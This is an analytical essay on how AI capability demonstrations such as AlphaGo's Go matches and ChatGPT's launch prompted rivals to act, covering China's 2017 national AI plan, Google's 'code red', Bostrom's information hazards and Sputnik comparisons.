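# Capability demonstrations that provoked rivals, from AlphaGo in China to ChatGPT at Google

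## What does a public demonstration tell a rival?

A capability demonstration shows outsiders what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. It may be a match against a human champion, a product that anyone can try, or a paper with test results. Competing companies and governments learn from it too, and some go on to build a similar system. The standard examples are AlphaGo in China and ChatGPT at Google.

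In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go built by DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 a later version beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, at Wuzhen in eastern China, and on 20 July 2017 the Chinese State Council released its national AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese venture-capital fund, said in a text on the Asia Society's website that China plunged "overnight" into an AI fever after the Seoul match. He compared the mood with America's after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. The Star Tribune, reviewing his book *AI Superpowers*, dated China's "Sputnik moment" to 27 May 2017, when Ke lost the last of three games.

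The other episode involved two companies. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency over a competitor's product. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the phrase was not his, but he did not deny that someone had used it (Fortune, 2023).

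In both stories, somebody demonstrates a system, a rival acts, and the storyteller says the first event caused the second. The significance of these stories depends on two questions. The first is what the demonstration changed, given that the rival might have done the same thing anyway, perhaps only a little later. The second is how far the demonstrator (the company, laboratory or state that made the demonstration) is responsible for what followed, given that the rival freely chose to build its own system. The questions come in that order because nobody can be responsible for a change that never took place.

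### What outsiders can learn from one demonstration

The most basic thing a rival learns from a public demonstration is that the capability is possible, which is more informative if the rival had doubted it. Sixth Tone (2017) described Go as a game long thought beyond AI, so a Chinese university or ministry could well have learned something from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Google was in a different position in 2022 because, according to the *Times* article excerpted by beSpacific, its own researchers had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT, and it had already built a chatbot that could rival it.

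Outsiders can often work out roughly what a demonstrated system cost, though developers seldom publish the figure. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* studies how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. Including trial runs and preliminary experiments, the estimate is about $49 million. A large technology company can see from such figures that it could afford to follow, and a university department can see that it could not. The cost also falls quickly. By the same study's estimates, Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3 from May 2022, cost about $6 million in all, and its core team had 11 people against OpenAI's 25. Better chips explain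 part of the drop, and published insights and free software made the job easier. A rival that expects to spend as much as the leader did will therefore probably overestimate the cost of following.

A public demonstration can also reveal demand, which even the demonstrator may not know beforehand. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to a tweet from OpenAI's president. However skilled Google was at building chatbots, it could not have known that number until someone released one to the public.

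A rival can also learn that a competitor is ahead. The clearest case came in December 2025, when the roles of 2022 were reversed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" as Google's Gemini gained ground. OpenAI already knew that chatbots work and that people want them, so Altman was presumably reacting to how its models compared with Google's. His memo also promised a model for the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations, so part of OpenAI's response existed before he declared the code red.

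A company that already has a similar system also learns from a launch that a competitor is willing to release one. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Pichai said in October 2025 that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" in 2022 and was risky to release, and that he "knew the window had shifted" when ChatGPT appeared. By his account, Google already had the technology and learned that the public would tolerate a flawed product. Pichai was speaking three years later and had a reputation to protect, but his account fits earlier reports that Google had a working chatbot.

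### Knowing that and knowing how

None of these messages includes instructions for building the system. Feasibility information is the knowledge that something can be done. Method information is the knowledge of how it was done, including the designs, code, data and training recipes. A spectator at the match in Seoul learned that a program could beat Lee Sedol, but not how to write one. News about cost, demand, a competitor's lead or its readiness to release can likewise help a rival decide whether to try, but not how to do it.

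Real demonstrations often mix the two. OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 but let customers use the model only through its own service. Rethink Priorities found that most of the relevant technical insights became public, and that imitators' main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by engineering expertise. Meta took 23 months after GPT-3's publication to replicate it. Google and DeepMind, the study found, already had the engineers, data and computers, but didn't appreciate how useful such models are or how predictably they improve with size. News of OpenAI's success was therefore most useful to the rivals that already had the other things they needed.

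That finding rests on nine case studies and a good deal of the author's judgement. It also shows that knowing something is feasible can come close to knowing how to do it. If the method is largely to build a bigger version of an existing model, news that the bigger model works reveals a fair part of the method.

### Bostrom's information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted the hazards partly by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and so corresponds to method information. Four of his other types fit capability demonstrations.

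An idea hazard is a risk that a general idea creates, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb. He adds that "the mere demonstration that something (such as a nuclear bomb) is possible" can make someone more likely to replicate it. GPT-3 is a fair counterpart in AI, because Google and DeepMind had been missing the general idea that larger models perform better.

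A public demonstration can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard by drawing a rival's attention to an idea that is already in the open literature. He reasons that an adversary looking for a promising avenue faces a vast search, and that anyone who points to a good one shortens it. When AlphaGo played in Seoul, tens of millions of people in China watched live streams, by Google's count, and even an official who had never read machine-learning research could now see where to look. Rethink Priorities also ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up imitators of GPT-3, above donated computing power and free software.

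A signalling hazard arises when an action can reveal a hidden quality of whoever performs it, apart from the action's content. Bostrom's example is a scholar who avoids a topic for fear of looking like a crank. His definition also covers the release of ChatGPT, because competitors could tell from it how much public error OpenAI was prepared to risk.

A template hazard arises when people copy a pattern they have been shown. Bostrom mentions that a competitor might imitate a firm's processes and organisational structures. After November 2022, the pattern was ChatGPT's text box, where anyone could type a question and get an answer in prose. Google soon offered selected users a chatbot named Bard, which The Week's *How ChatGPT breathed new life into the internet search wars* described as similar to ChatGPT. Template hazards are the type closest to method information, since anyone can study a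 product's outward design on the screen.

The word "hazard" implies harm, but Bostrom does not say how common or serious such harms are. A company whose competitor catches up suffers what he calls a competitiveness hazard. It would take a separate argument to show that a second chatbot or a national AI plan leaves anyone else worse off.

### Sputnik, 1957

The phrase "Sputnik moment", for an event that supposedly shocks a country into a technological effort, goes back to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. American satellite and missile work was already well under way. President Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts*, recalled that the White House had announced a satellite programme in July 1955. The Navy's Project Vanguard was to launch the satellite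 on rockets separate from the ballistic missiles, which had priority for resources. He said that merging the two efforts could have put an American satellite in orbit already. In September 1956 the Army had a Jupiter-C rocket on the pad at Cape Canaveral that was not meant to reach orbit but lacked only a working fourth stage to do so, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, reports that the launch "had not come as a surprise", and the head of Vanguard reports one satellite finished and three more in progress. But Donald Quarles of the Defense Department conceded at the same meeting that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had believed. Outside the government, many people took Sputnik as proof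 that the Soviets had a working intercontinental missile, according to a history by NASA, the American space agency. The historian Zuoyue Wang contrasts the physicist Edward Teller, who called Sputnik a defeat "worse than Pearl Harbor" and wanted more nuclear weapons, with moderate scientists who wanted better research and education. Eisenhower sided largely with the moderates. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, observes that when Barack Obama announced "our generation's Sputnik moment" in 2011, he used the comparison to argue for spending on clean energy.

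### Pursuit and date shift

Pursuit is a rival's decision to start, enlarge or bring forward its own work after a demonstration, whether or not the demonstration caused it. For example, Fortune (2016) reported that within weeks of the match in Seoul, Chinese computer-Go researchers were planning to challenge AlphaGo by the end of 2016. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* describes how Google reassigned whole departments to new AI products. Eisenhower also chose pursuit when he asked the Army, four days after Sputnik, to ready a Jupiter-C to launch a satellite. A new name can make pursuit look larger than it is. By NASA's own figures, 8,000 of the 8,240 staff it had when it opened on 1 October 1958 came from the aeronautics agency it replaced.

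The date shift is how much earlier a rival acts because of the demonstration. If the rival acts on date T₁ and would otherwise have acted on T₀, the date shift is T₀ − T₁. Historians can look up T₁ but can only estimate T₀.

The estimate for the first American satellite is unusually good because a timetable existed. Vanguard's May 1957 schedule put the first fully instrumented satellite in March 1958, and the Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. Sputnik therefore brought the first American satellite forward by a month or two, provided that Vanguard would have kept to its schedule. The true shift could be smaller or larger. Vanguard's test launch in December 1957 carried a small satellite, and if it had succeeded, there would have been no shift. But the rocket rose about a yard and exploded, which casts doubt on the March date.

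The United States had no timetable for founding NASA. Without Sputnik, it might have founded a civilian space agency a few years later, or never, so Sputnik could have brought the date forward by months or by much longer. The same demonstration can barely speed up a project that is already under way and still prompt commitments that nobody had planned. Google was already working on its chatbot in November 2022, and NDTV quotes Pichai's guess that, without ChatGPT, Google would have released it "maybe a few months down the line".

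## Did AlphaGo set off China's national AI plan?

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. The belief that AlphaGo changed Chinese policy starts from this timing, and Kai-Fu Lee tells the story in that order in *AI Superpowers* (2018). But a large government rarely writes a national plan in two months, and parts of the Chinese state were interested in AI before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016.

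### The matches in Seoul and Wuzhen

Few people expected AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. In 2014, according to Quartz, observers still thought such a victory was a decade away. AlphaGo had beaten a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but one of its developers told Haikara, writing for the University of Toronto, that no one had expected it to improve so much in the following months. The five games ran from 9 to 15 March 2016, and Lee won only the fourth, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AlphaGo*. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that, by Google's calculation, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Television networks in China, South Korea and Japan carried the match live.

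The second match took place in China, but most Chinese people could not watch it live. A video editor at a Shanghai streaming company told Quartz that the ban reached the company on 19 May 2017, four days before the first game, and that it had to call back staff it had already sent to Wuzhen. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* attributed news of the ban to China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship. The Jakarta Post (2017) quoted the leaked notice, which banned live coverage "in any form, without exception", including text commentary. Macau Daily Times reported that none of China's dozens of video sites showed the games live, though a recording of the first appeared on Youku the following night. According to Sixth Tone, keen fans followed the games on websites that copied each move onto a virtual board.

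Chinese officials do not explain censorship orders, so outsiders can only guess at the motive. One common explanation is that the government did not want the country to watch its champion lose at a game invented in China. Macau Daily Times pointed instead to Beijing's hostility towards Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. The instructions that journalists described to Quartz fit this second explanation fairly well. One publication had orders not to mention Google's name, and another could name the company but not write about its products.

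The ban also weakens the comparison with Sputnik, which Americans could see in the night sky and hear on their radios. Newsweek (2019), retelling Kai-Fu Lee's account, describes Ke losing "with most of China watching", which is very unlikely to be true of the live games. Officials could follow the match despite the censorship, but if Ke's defeat influenced them, it did so without the pressure of a mass live audience.

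### The 280 million viewers

The audience figure usually cited with this story is for the earlier match, in Seoul. Kai-Fu Lee writes that its five games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, but he names no source. The magazine The World of Chinese (2017) had mentioned "280 million live viewers" in July of that year, before his book came out, but did not say that they were Chinese. The same passage wrongly places AlphaGo's famous move in the third game instead of the second, so the magazine is not a strong source on the match.

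Google reported tens of millions of live-stream viewers in China, far fewer than Kai-Fu Lee's figure. It also reported 200 million page views for a hashtag on Weibo, a Chinese social network, but one person can view a page many times. Macau Daily Times later gave Google's figure as 60 million people watching online in China, and Haikara reported more than 60 million Chinese viewers for the first game. The Timeline of AlphaGo, a wiki, puts the worldwide audience at over 200 million, which is lower than Lee's figure for China alone.

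There are two plausible ways to reconcile the numbers. Five games with about 60 million viewers each would add up to 300 million, so the larger figure may include the same people several times. Or writers may have turned a worldwide total into a Chinese one as they repeated it. Until someone produces the original count, 60 million is the safer figure, and it is still a very large audience for a board game. The larger figure has been repeated more widely. Herman, an American commentator writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives it in almost the same words as Kai-Fu Lee, so his version adds no evidence.

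### What the State Council announced

*Full Translation* (2017), by the China specialists at DigiChina, shows that the State Council completed the plan on 8 July, twelve days before its release. The plan set targets for three dates. The dollar figures are conversions by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, who wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a careful early study of the plan.

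| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

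The money columns show gross output, or everything an industry sells to consumers and to other industries. A Chinese market-research firm put the output of the country's AI industry at about 10 billion yuan in 2016 and expected 15 billion in 2017, so the first target required a tenfold increase in three years. Ding cautions that the distinction between "core" and "related" industries is unclear, which leaves officials some room to declare success. Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *Beijing's AI Strategy* that the plan contained few concrete steps. He added that this is normal, because the central government uses such documents to tell lower officials what the leadership considers important.

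Ke Jie lost his last game to AlphaGo in Wuzhen on 27 May, only six weeks before the State Council finished the plan, so officials cannot have started drafting it in response to that match, though they may have strengthened a sentence or two afterwards. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, wrote in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) that drafting such a document takes real political capital, and that some phrases are there only to soothe offended parts of the bureaucracy. If AlphaGo prompted the plan, it must have done so through the earlier match in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan's release.

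In the plan's opening section, the State Council cites economic growth, an ageing population, public services, social stability and national security as its reasons for acting. It also notes that "the world's major developed countries" have made AI a major strategy and are issuing their own plans. The section doesn't mention AlphaGo, Go or Google, but the omission proves little, since a Chinese state document would be unlikely to credit an American company. Still, read alone, the section suggests that the government was responding to other governments.

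### The professors and the investor

The most direct evidence for AlphaGo's influence comes from two professors who had advised on the plan and spoke to *The New York Times* in July 2017. The newspaper did not name them. In Ding's summary, they called the victory a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider China's AI strategy immediately. Quartz, summarising the same reporting at the time, wrote more mildly that the defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions.

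The professors were in a position to know, and they had no obvious reason to flatter Google two months after Chinese censors had blocked broadcasts of its match. But nobody outside the newspaper can check who they were, which officials reacted, or what those officials then did. Academics who advise a government on AI also gain when the country treats AI as an emergency, because much of the money goes to research like theirs. And the professors were looking back over sixteen months with the plan already finished, which makes it easy to pick one vivid event as the beginning. Ding and Quartz were both relaying these interviews, so they count as one piece of testimony, though later writers often repeat the claim as if it had several sources.

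Kai-Fu Lee is a good separate source on the mood among investors and founders. His venture-capital fund is based in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where he describes founders rushing to re-engineer their businesses for AI or merely to rename them. He says much less about the government. He notes that the plan came less than two months after Ke's defeat and leaves the reader to infer a connection. He also writes that Chinese venture capitalists had "already responded to that call" by 2017, when they supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI. Since the plan appeared in the second half of July, at least some of that money must have come before it. According to Ding, more Chinese AI companies started up and more investment arrived in 2014–2016 than in all previous years, so the boom probably began before the match in Seoul as well.

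He had a stake in the story too. His book argued that China would, or at least might, overtake the United States in AI. Fortune (2018) summarised his reasons as the data from some 800 million internet users, a ferociously competitive business culture and state support. A sudden national awakening made a good opening for that argument, and it also suited him as the manager of a fund in Beijing. None of this makes his account false. He qualified it himself by saying that the excitement did not quite match America's reaction to Sputnik, which people who quote him tend to leave out.

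Records from 2016 are more useful than these recollections. Ding cites a Wuzhen Institute report which found that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu reached their highest peak of the year right after AlphaGo's victory. In April 2016, weeks after the match, military thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on what it meant for command and decision-making. (Ding gives the wrong month for the Seoul match in this passage and the wrong year for the Wuzhen match, but the order of events is right.) The workshop is the best evidence that AlphaGo drew the attention of people near the top of the Chinese state, because its title named the match and its organisers were not trying to explain the national plan in hindsight.

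But it shows only that China's armed forces were interested, and they had other reasons to be. In 2014 the US Department of Defense had announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology. According to Ding, the Chinese military responded by revising its own modernisation plans to put more money into AI. So some of the people in that room in April 2016 had a reason to be there besides AlphaGo.

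### Plans that were already under way

Ding calls it a myth that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 document. He traces the general approach to a February 2006 science plan, which promised long-term research money and set up sixteen large national projects. In 2015 the government launched "Internet Plus", a programme to spread digital technology through the economy. Four agencies then issued an "Internet Plus" implementation plan for AI, which covered 2016 to 2018 and aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. In 2017 the State Council cited that programme as part of the foundation for its own plan.

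Some of these documents are better evidence of AlphaGo's influence than others. Internet Plus came before AlphaGo and cannot have been a response to it. A robotics plan came out in April 2016, only weeks after the match, but three ministries had to agree on it, so they had almost certainly drafted most of it earlier. The other 2016 plans are harder to judge. One of them, for strategic industries, ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and AlphaGo may have influenced that ranking.

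The most important precursor to the plan is "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the state. Its leading advocate, the computer scientist Pan Yunhe, set out the case in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). He writes in the introduction that AlphaGo's victory shocked the media and drew a new wave of attention to the field, and he later uses AlphaGo as an example of turning large amounts of data into knowledge. But the introduction also mentions IBM's medical system Watson, Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing and about 140 acquisitions of AI firms by large technology companies.

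Pan's main argument for AI 2.0 does not depend on AlphaGo. He holds that two forces drive AI, research and the surrounding "information environment" with its social goals, and that the environment is always the stronger. In his view, phones, sensors and online services had changed that environment, and China had practical uses for the AI that would follow. He cites more than 330 Chinese cities building "intelligent city" systems and a 54% rise in industrial robot sales, to 56,000 in 2014.

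Pan does not say when the Academy began its work on AI 2.0, only that it had expanded its research on intelligent cities, big data and smart manufacturing "in recent years". The AlphaGo match in March 2016 could have inspired that work only if the work began afterwards. If it began earlier, the match can only have helped advance an existing proposal.

Bureaucratic rivalry may also explain the 2017 plan. Laskai asked why the State Council needed one when Shanghai, Tianjin and several ministries already had AI policies (Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund a month earlier) and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily. He concluded that the Ministry of Science and Technology was trying to regain control of the subject from other ministries and the academies. In another part of the translators' analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster likewise saw a ministry in decline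 using AI to stay relevant. The plan created an AI office inside that ministry and, as Ding noticed, did not mention the other three agencies behind the earlier implementation plan.

Twelve days after the plan came out, the translators published an analysis that explained it without mentioning AlphaGo. They evidently thought readers could understand the plan as a product of central planning, economic need and competition among ministries. They were not denying that the match mattered, and one of them, Elsa Kania, is Ding's source for the military workshop.

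The American government may also have provided a model. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches for AI jumped again. Ding cites analysts who noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. In a 2017 book, researchers at Tencent and a Chinese government institute wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy. Ding takes this as evidence that Chinese planners used American strategy as a reference point, though he warns that analysts tend to assume other governments see events as they do. If he is right, the Chinese plan is partly what Bostrom calls a template hazard, with the template coming from the White House rather than DeepMind.

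### The missing megaproject

Dates in Ding's report let us test the story. In July 2016 the Chinese government announced fifteen science and technology "megaprojects" to run until 2030, including quantum communication, cybersecurity and neuroscience but not AI. It added the Academy's AI 2.0 proposal as a sixteenth only in February 2017. Megaprojects come with substantial funding, although Ding mentions a cynical view that they merely repackage existing programmes.

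In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, the Chinese government published a list of its scientific priorities for the next fourteen years that did not include AI. This is evidence against the idea that China changed course overnight, though the list may have been too far advanced to reopen. The science plan of 2006 had involved some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers and took years to finish, so AI's absence could reflect slow procedure more than indifference. If so, the "immediate" reconsideration that the professors described had changed what officials were discussing but not yet what they planned to fund.

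The addition in February 2017 means that something raised AI's standing in the preceding seven months. AlphaGo's influence could have spread slowly through seminars and proposals. The first Obama report and Pan's article also came out in those months. The dates are not enough to separate these influences, which may well have reinforced one another. An official who had watched AlphaGo win would probably have read an American strategy paper on AI with more interest.

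AI had already been a megaproject for three months when Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* described an AI boom already under way at the time of the match. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, as many as 120 students were turning up for a machine-learning course with 60 places. A Tsinghua professor expected the event to "trigger a new round of thinking", which implies there had been earlier rounds.

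### Cause, accelerator or story

China would probably have produced a national AI plan without AlphaGo. The government regularly wrote such plans, and it already had a programme that covered AI, a ministry that wanted to take charge of the subject and a foreign example to follow. Ding's report also names economic growth as the main force behind China's interest in AI, and China would have needed that growth without AlphaGo.

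The evidence best fits a more modest claim, that because of AlphaGo, China adopted the plan sooner, or with higher aims, than it otherwise would have. This explains the peak in searches, the workshop in April 2016 and the professors' testimony, and it is compatible with everything that came before the match. Ding takes roughly this view. He calls the victory over Lee Sedol a turning point but insists that the plan formalised work already in progress.

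If AlphaGo accelerated the plan, it would have done so mainly by drawing attention. DeepMind had described AlphaGo's method in *Nature* before the match, and Pan cites that paper and summarises the technique in a sentence. Chinese computer scientists therefore already had much of the information about the method, and the match in Seoul showed them that it worked against one of the best players in the world. Ministers and generals learned from the match that they ought to ask their scientists about the field. Bostrom calls this kind of effect an attention hazard.

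On a more sceptical reading, "China's Sputnik moment" is chiefly a story that people told to win support for plans they already had. *This is China's Sputnik moment*, by the media scholar Bingchun Meng (2023), partly supports this reading. Drawing on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, it argues that international capital and China's development-minded state have come to talk about AI in much the same way, while the politics in practice varies with local conditions and the people involved. Kai-Fu Lee's account is a good example of that shared language, since he is an investor describing government policy as a national awakening. The shocking defeat was useful to the Academy, which wanted a megaproject, to the science ministry, which wanted control, and to investors, who wanted a boom.

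The evidence that people deliberately used the AlphaGo story to win state support is circumstantial. Pan's article comes closest, as a request for such support that lists AlphaGo among its reasons, but the match plays a small part in it. The sceptical reading can also be true even if AlphaGo sped up the plan. Suppose the Academy's scientists had wanted a large AI programme for years, and ministers agreed to it only after hearing about Lee Sedol's defeat. The scientists would have been using the match as an argument, but it would still have changed what the government did. AlphaGo would have had no influence only if ministers would have agreed just as soon without it, perhaps after reading the American reports.

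AlphaGo therefore most likely sped up or enlarged a plan that China would have made in some form anyway. The size of the effect is much less certain. Dated drafts of the AI 2.0 proposal, or minutes from the months before February 2017, could resolve much of that uncertainty, and would be better evidence than further recollections.

### Later "Sputnik moments" in the United States

Americans soon used the story as well. Herman repeated Kai-Fu Lee's account of China's supposed reaction to AlphaGo, an American company's program, to argue that the United States should compete harder with China.

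In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen applied the label "Sputnik moment" to a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, which was released that month and came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests at a much lower price. Alice Han, in Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, reports that American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value and that the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in one day. She doubts that R1 was as capable in practice as the American models, and suggests that historians might see AlphaGo as the true Sputnik moment, with companies like DeepSeek as its result. A commission that advises Congress on China had already called for an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project in November 2024, two months before R1's release seemed to justify one.

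By July 2026, DeepSeek had become the standard of comparison. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT, according to *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026). *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that the model had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive approach to AI. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, called the Chinese gains "concerning" and blamed American regulation for holding back innovation, according to *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (ANI, 2026).

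## What did ChatGPT change at Google?

Google had been building chatbots for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so its engineers already knew the technology worked. Its reaction therefore helps to show what else a rival can learn from a launch. That reaction is also much better documented than China's response to AlphaGo. Within five months, journalists had obtained internal memos, slides and recordings, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since discussed the episode in several interviews.

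### What Google already had

The "T" in ChatGPT stands for "transformer", a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Pichai said the researchers had been trying to improve machine translation. Google then used transformer models called BERT and MUM to help its search engine interpret queries and web pages. Pichai credits these models with some of the biggest jumps in search quality of those years. So Google was making good use of transformers, but few users would notice them.

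Google was more reluctant to let the public talk to a chatbot. In 2020 it announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* article that drew on 15 current and former employees of the two companies. LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) followed. Pichai said in Hard Fork's podcast interview *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023) that Google built LaMDA for conversation because it had run into the limits of the technology behind its voice assistant. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made LaMDA famous in the summer of 2022 by claiming it was sentient. A small number of outsiders could try a constrained version in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google also had PaLM, a larger language model announced in April 2022, which Pichai later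 described as more capable than the version of LaMDA that Google first released.

These systems were unfinished. Fortune (2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT came out and soon found it of little use to him. Even Google's engineers could struggle to get access to its best models. In *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published by Insurance Journal, a former employee described colleagues trying out ideas on other companies' models before looking for a way through Google's bureaucracy.

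Google's executives explained their caution at a staff meeting in December 2022, after an employee asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", given that Google had long had LaMDA. According to Entrepreneur, Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that the technology carried a "reputational risk" and that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". People expected correct answers from Google, and chatbots made things up.

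Google also had a commercial reason to wait, though Dean is not reported to have mentioned it. Grant and Metz noted that advertising had brought in more than 80% of its revenue the year before, and someone who gets a full answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertisement. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told them that the company had "a business model issue". It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with the worry about reputation, since both were reasons to wait as long as no competitor had a popular chatbot.

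### From the launch to the merger

Google's leaders at first acknowledged the demand for conversation with computers but defended their caution. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Dean and the top lawyer, Kent Walker, met to discuss the company's AI projects. At about the same time, Dean told staff that conversation with a computer "really strikes a need that people seem to have", then immediately turned to its problems, 9to5Google (2022) reported on 14 December.

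The *Times* published its report of a "code red" a week later, on 21 December. (The date comes from the time stamp on *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity* (2022), Business Insider's summary for Indian readers.) Google had moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products until its conference in May. Some were to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E, which more than three million people had already used, so the emergency extended beyond chatbots. Casey Newton, a co-host of Hard Fork, understood that many employees' bonuses and promotions now depended on an AI-related goal. The Decoder, relaying Bloomberg, described an order giving Google months to add generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to every major service with more than a billion users.

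Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019. According to a *Times* article that Khaleej Times republished, they came back for several meetings in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine. They stayed involved after those meetings. Pichai said in March 2023 that Brin had been spending time with the engineers, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that both founders were deeply involved.

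The same *Times* article described slides listing more than 20 products for 2023, including a wallpaper maker for phones, a tool for viewing shoes in three dimensions and the third version of AI Test Kitchen. Google is unlikely to have conceived all of them in the few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the council was reviewing plans for some of them when it met in December. ChatGPT may have brought their release forward or only led Google to include them in a more urgent-looking presentation. Google was also cutting about 12,000 jobs that January, so it was moving resources into AI while shrinking elsewhere.

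In February, Google told its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported. By then, Microsoft was about to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. According to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, Microsoft invited journalists on 2 February to an event on the 7th, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on the 6th. The public could not yet use it. In Google's demonstration, Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Microsoft's demonstration also had errors. Fortune (2023) reported that the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton found several, including false figures for the clothing company Gap's earnings.

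Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president, later denied in court that the company had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. "I don't think you can make that conclusion," she said, and pointed to the errors in Microsoft's announcement. She was testifying in an antitrust case against Google, and Microsoft's errors have no bearing on why Google chose that date. Employees complained at the time that the announcement was rushed, and Google, with nothing yet to offer the public, had little other reason to make it the day before Microsoft's event. Google rushed only the announcement, though, and took another six weeks to open Bard to some users, on 21 March. Bard then used what Pichai called a "lightweight and efficient version of LaMDA", which he compared to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race with more powerful cars.

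On 20 April 2023 Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind to "significantly accelerate" its progress. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented this as the latest move to avoid falling behind. Google had also just learned that Samsung was considering Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk, according to Fortune. ChatGPT alone is therefore a weaker explanation for the merger than for the meetings and reassignments of December 2022, which took place before the new Bing existed.

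### A lower bar for release

A company can bring a product out sooner by working faster or by accepting more faults. Google did both.

The strongest evidence is the slide presentation from January 2023, because Google prepared it for internal use, before the arguments about Bard began. According to the slides, Google had set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and was pressing the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Development teams could conduct some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Accuracy and safety were priorities for the search chatbot, while in other products Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without expecting to prevent it. By Google's own analysis, its tools recognised hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content less well than OpenAI said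 its tools did.

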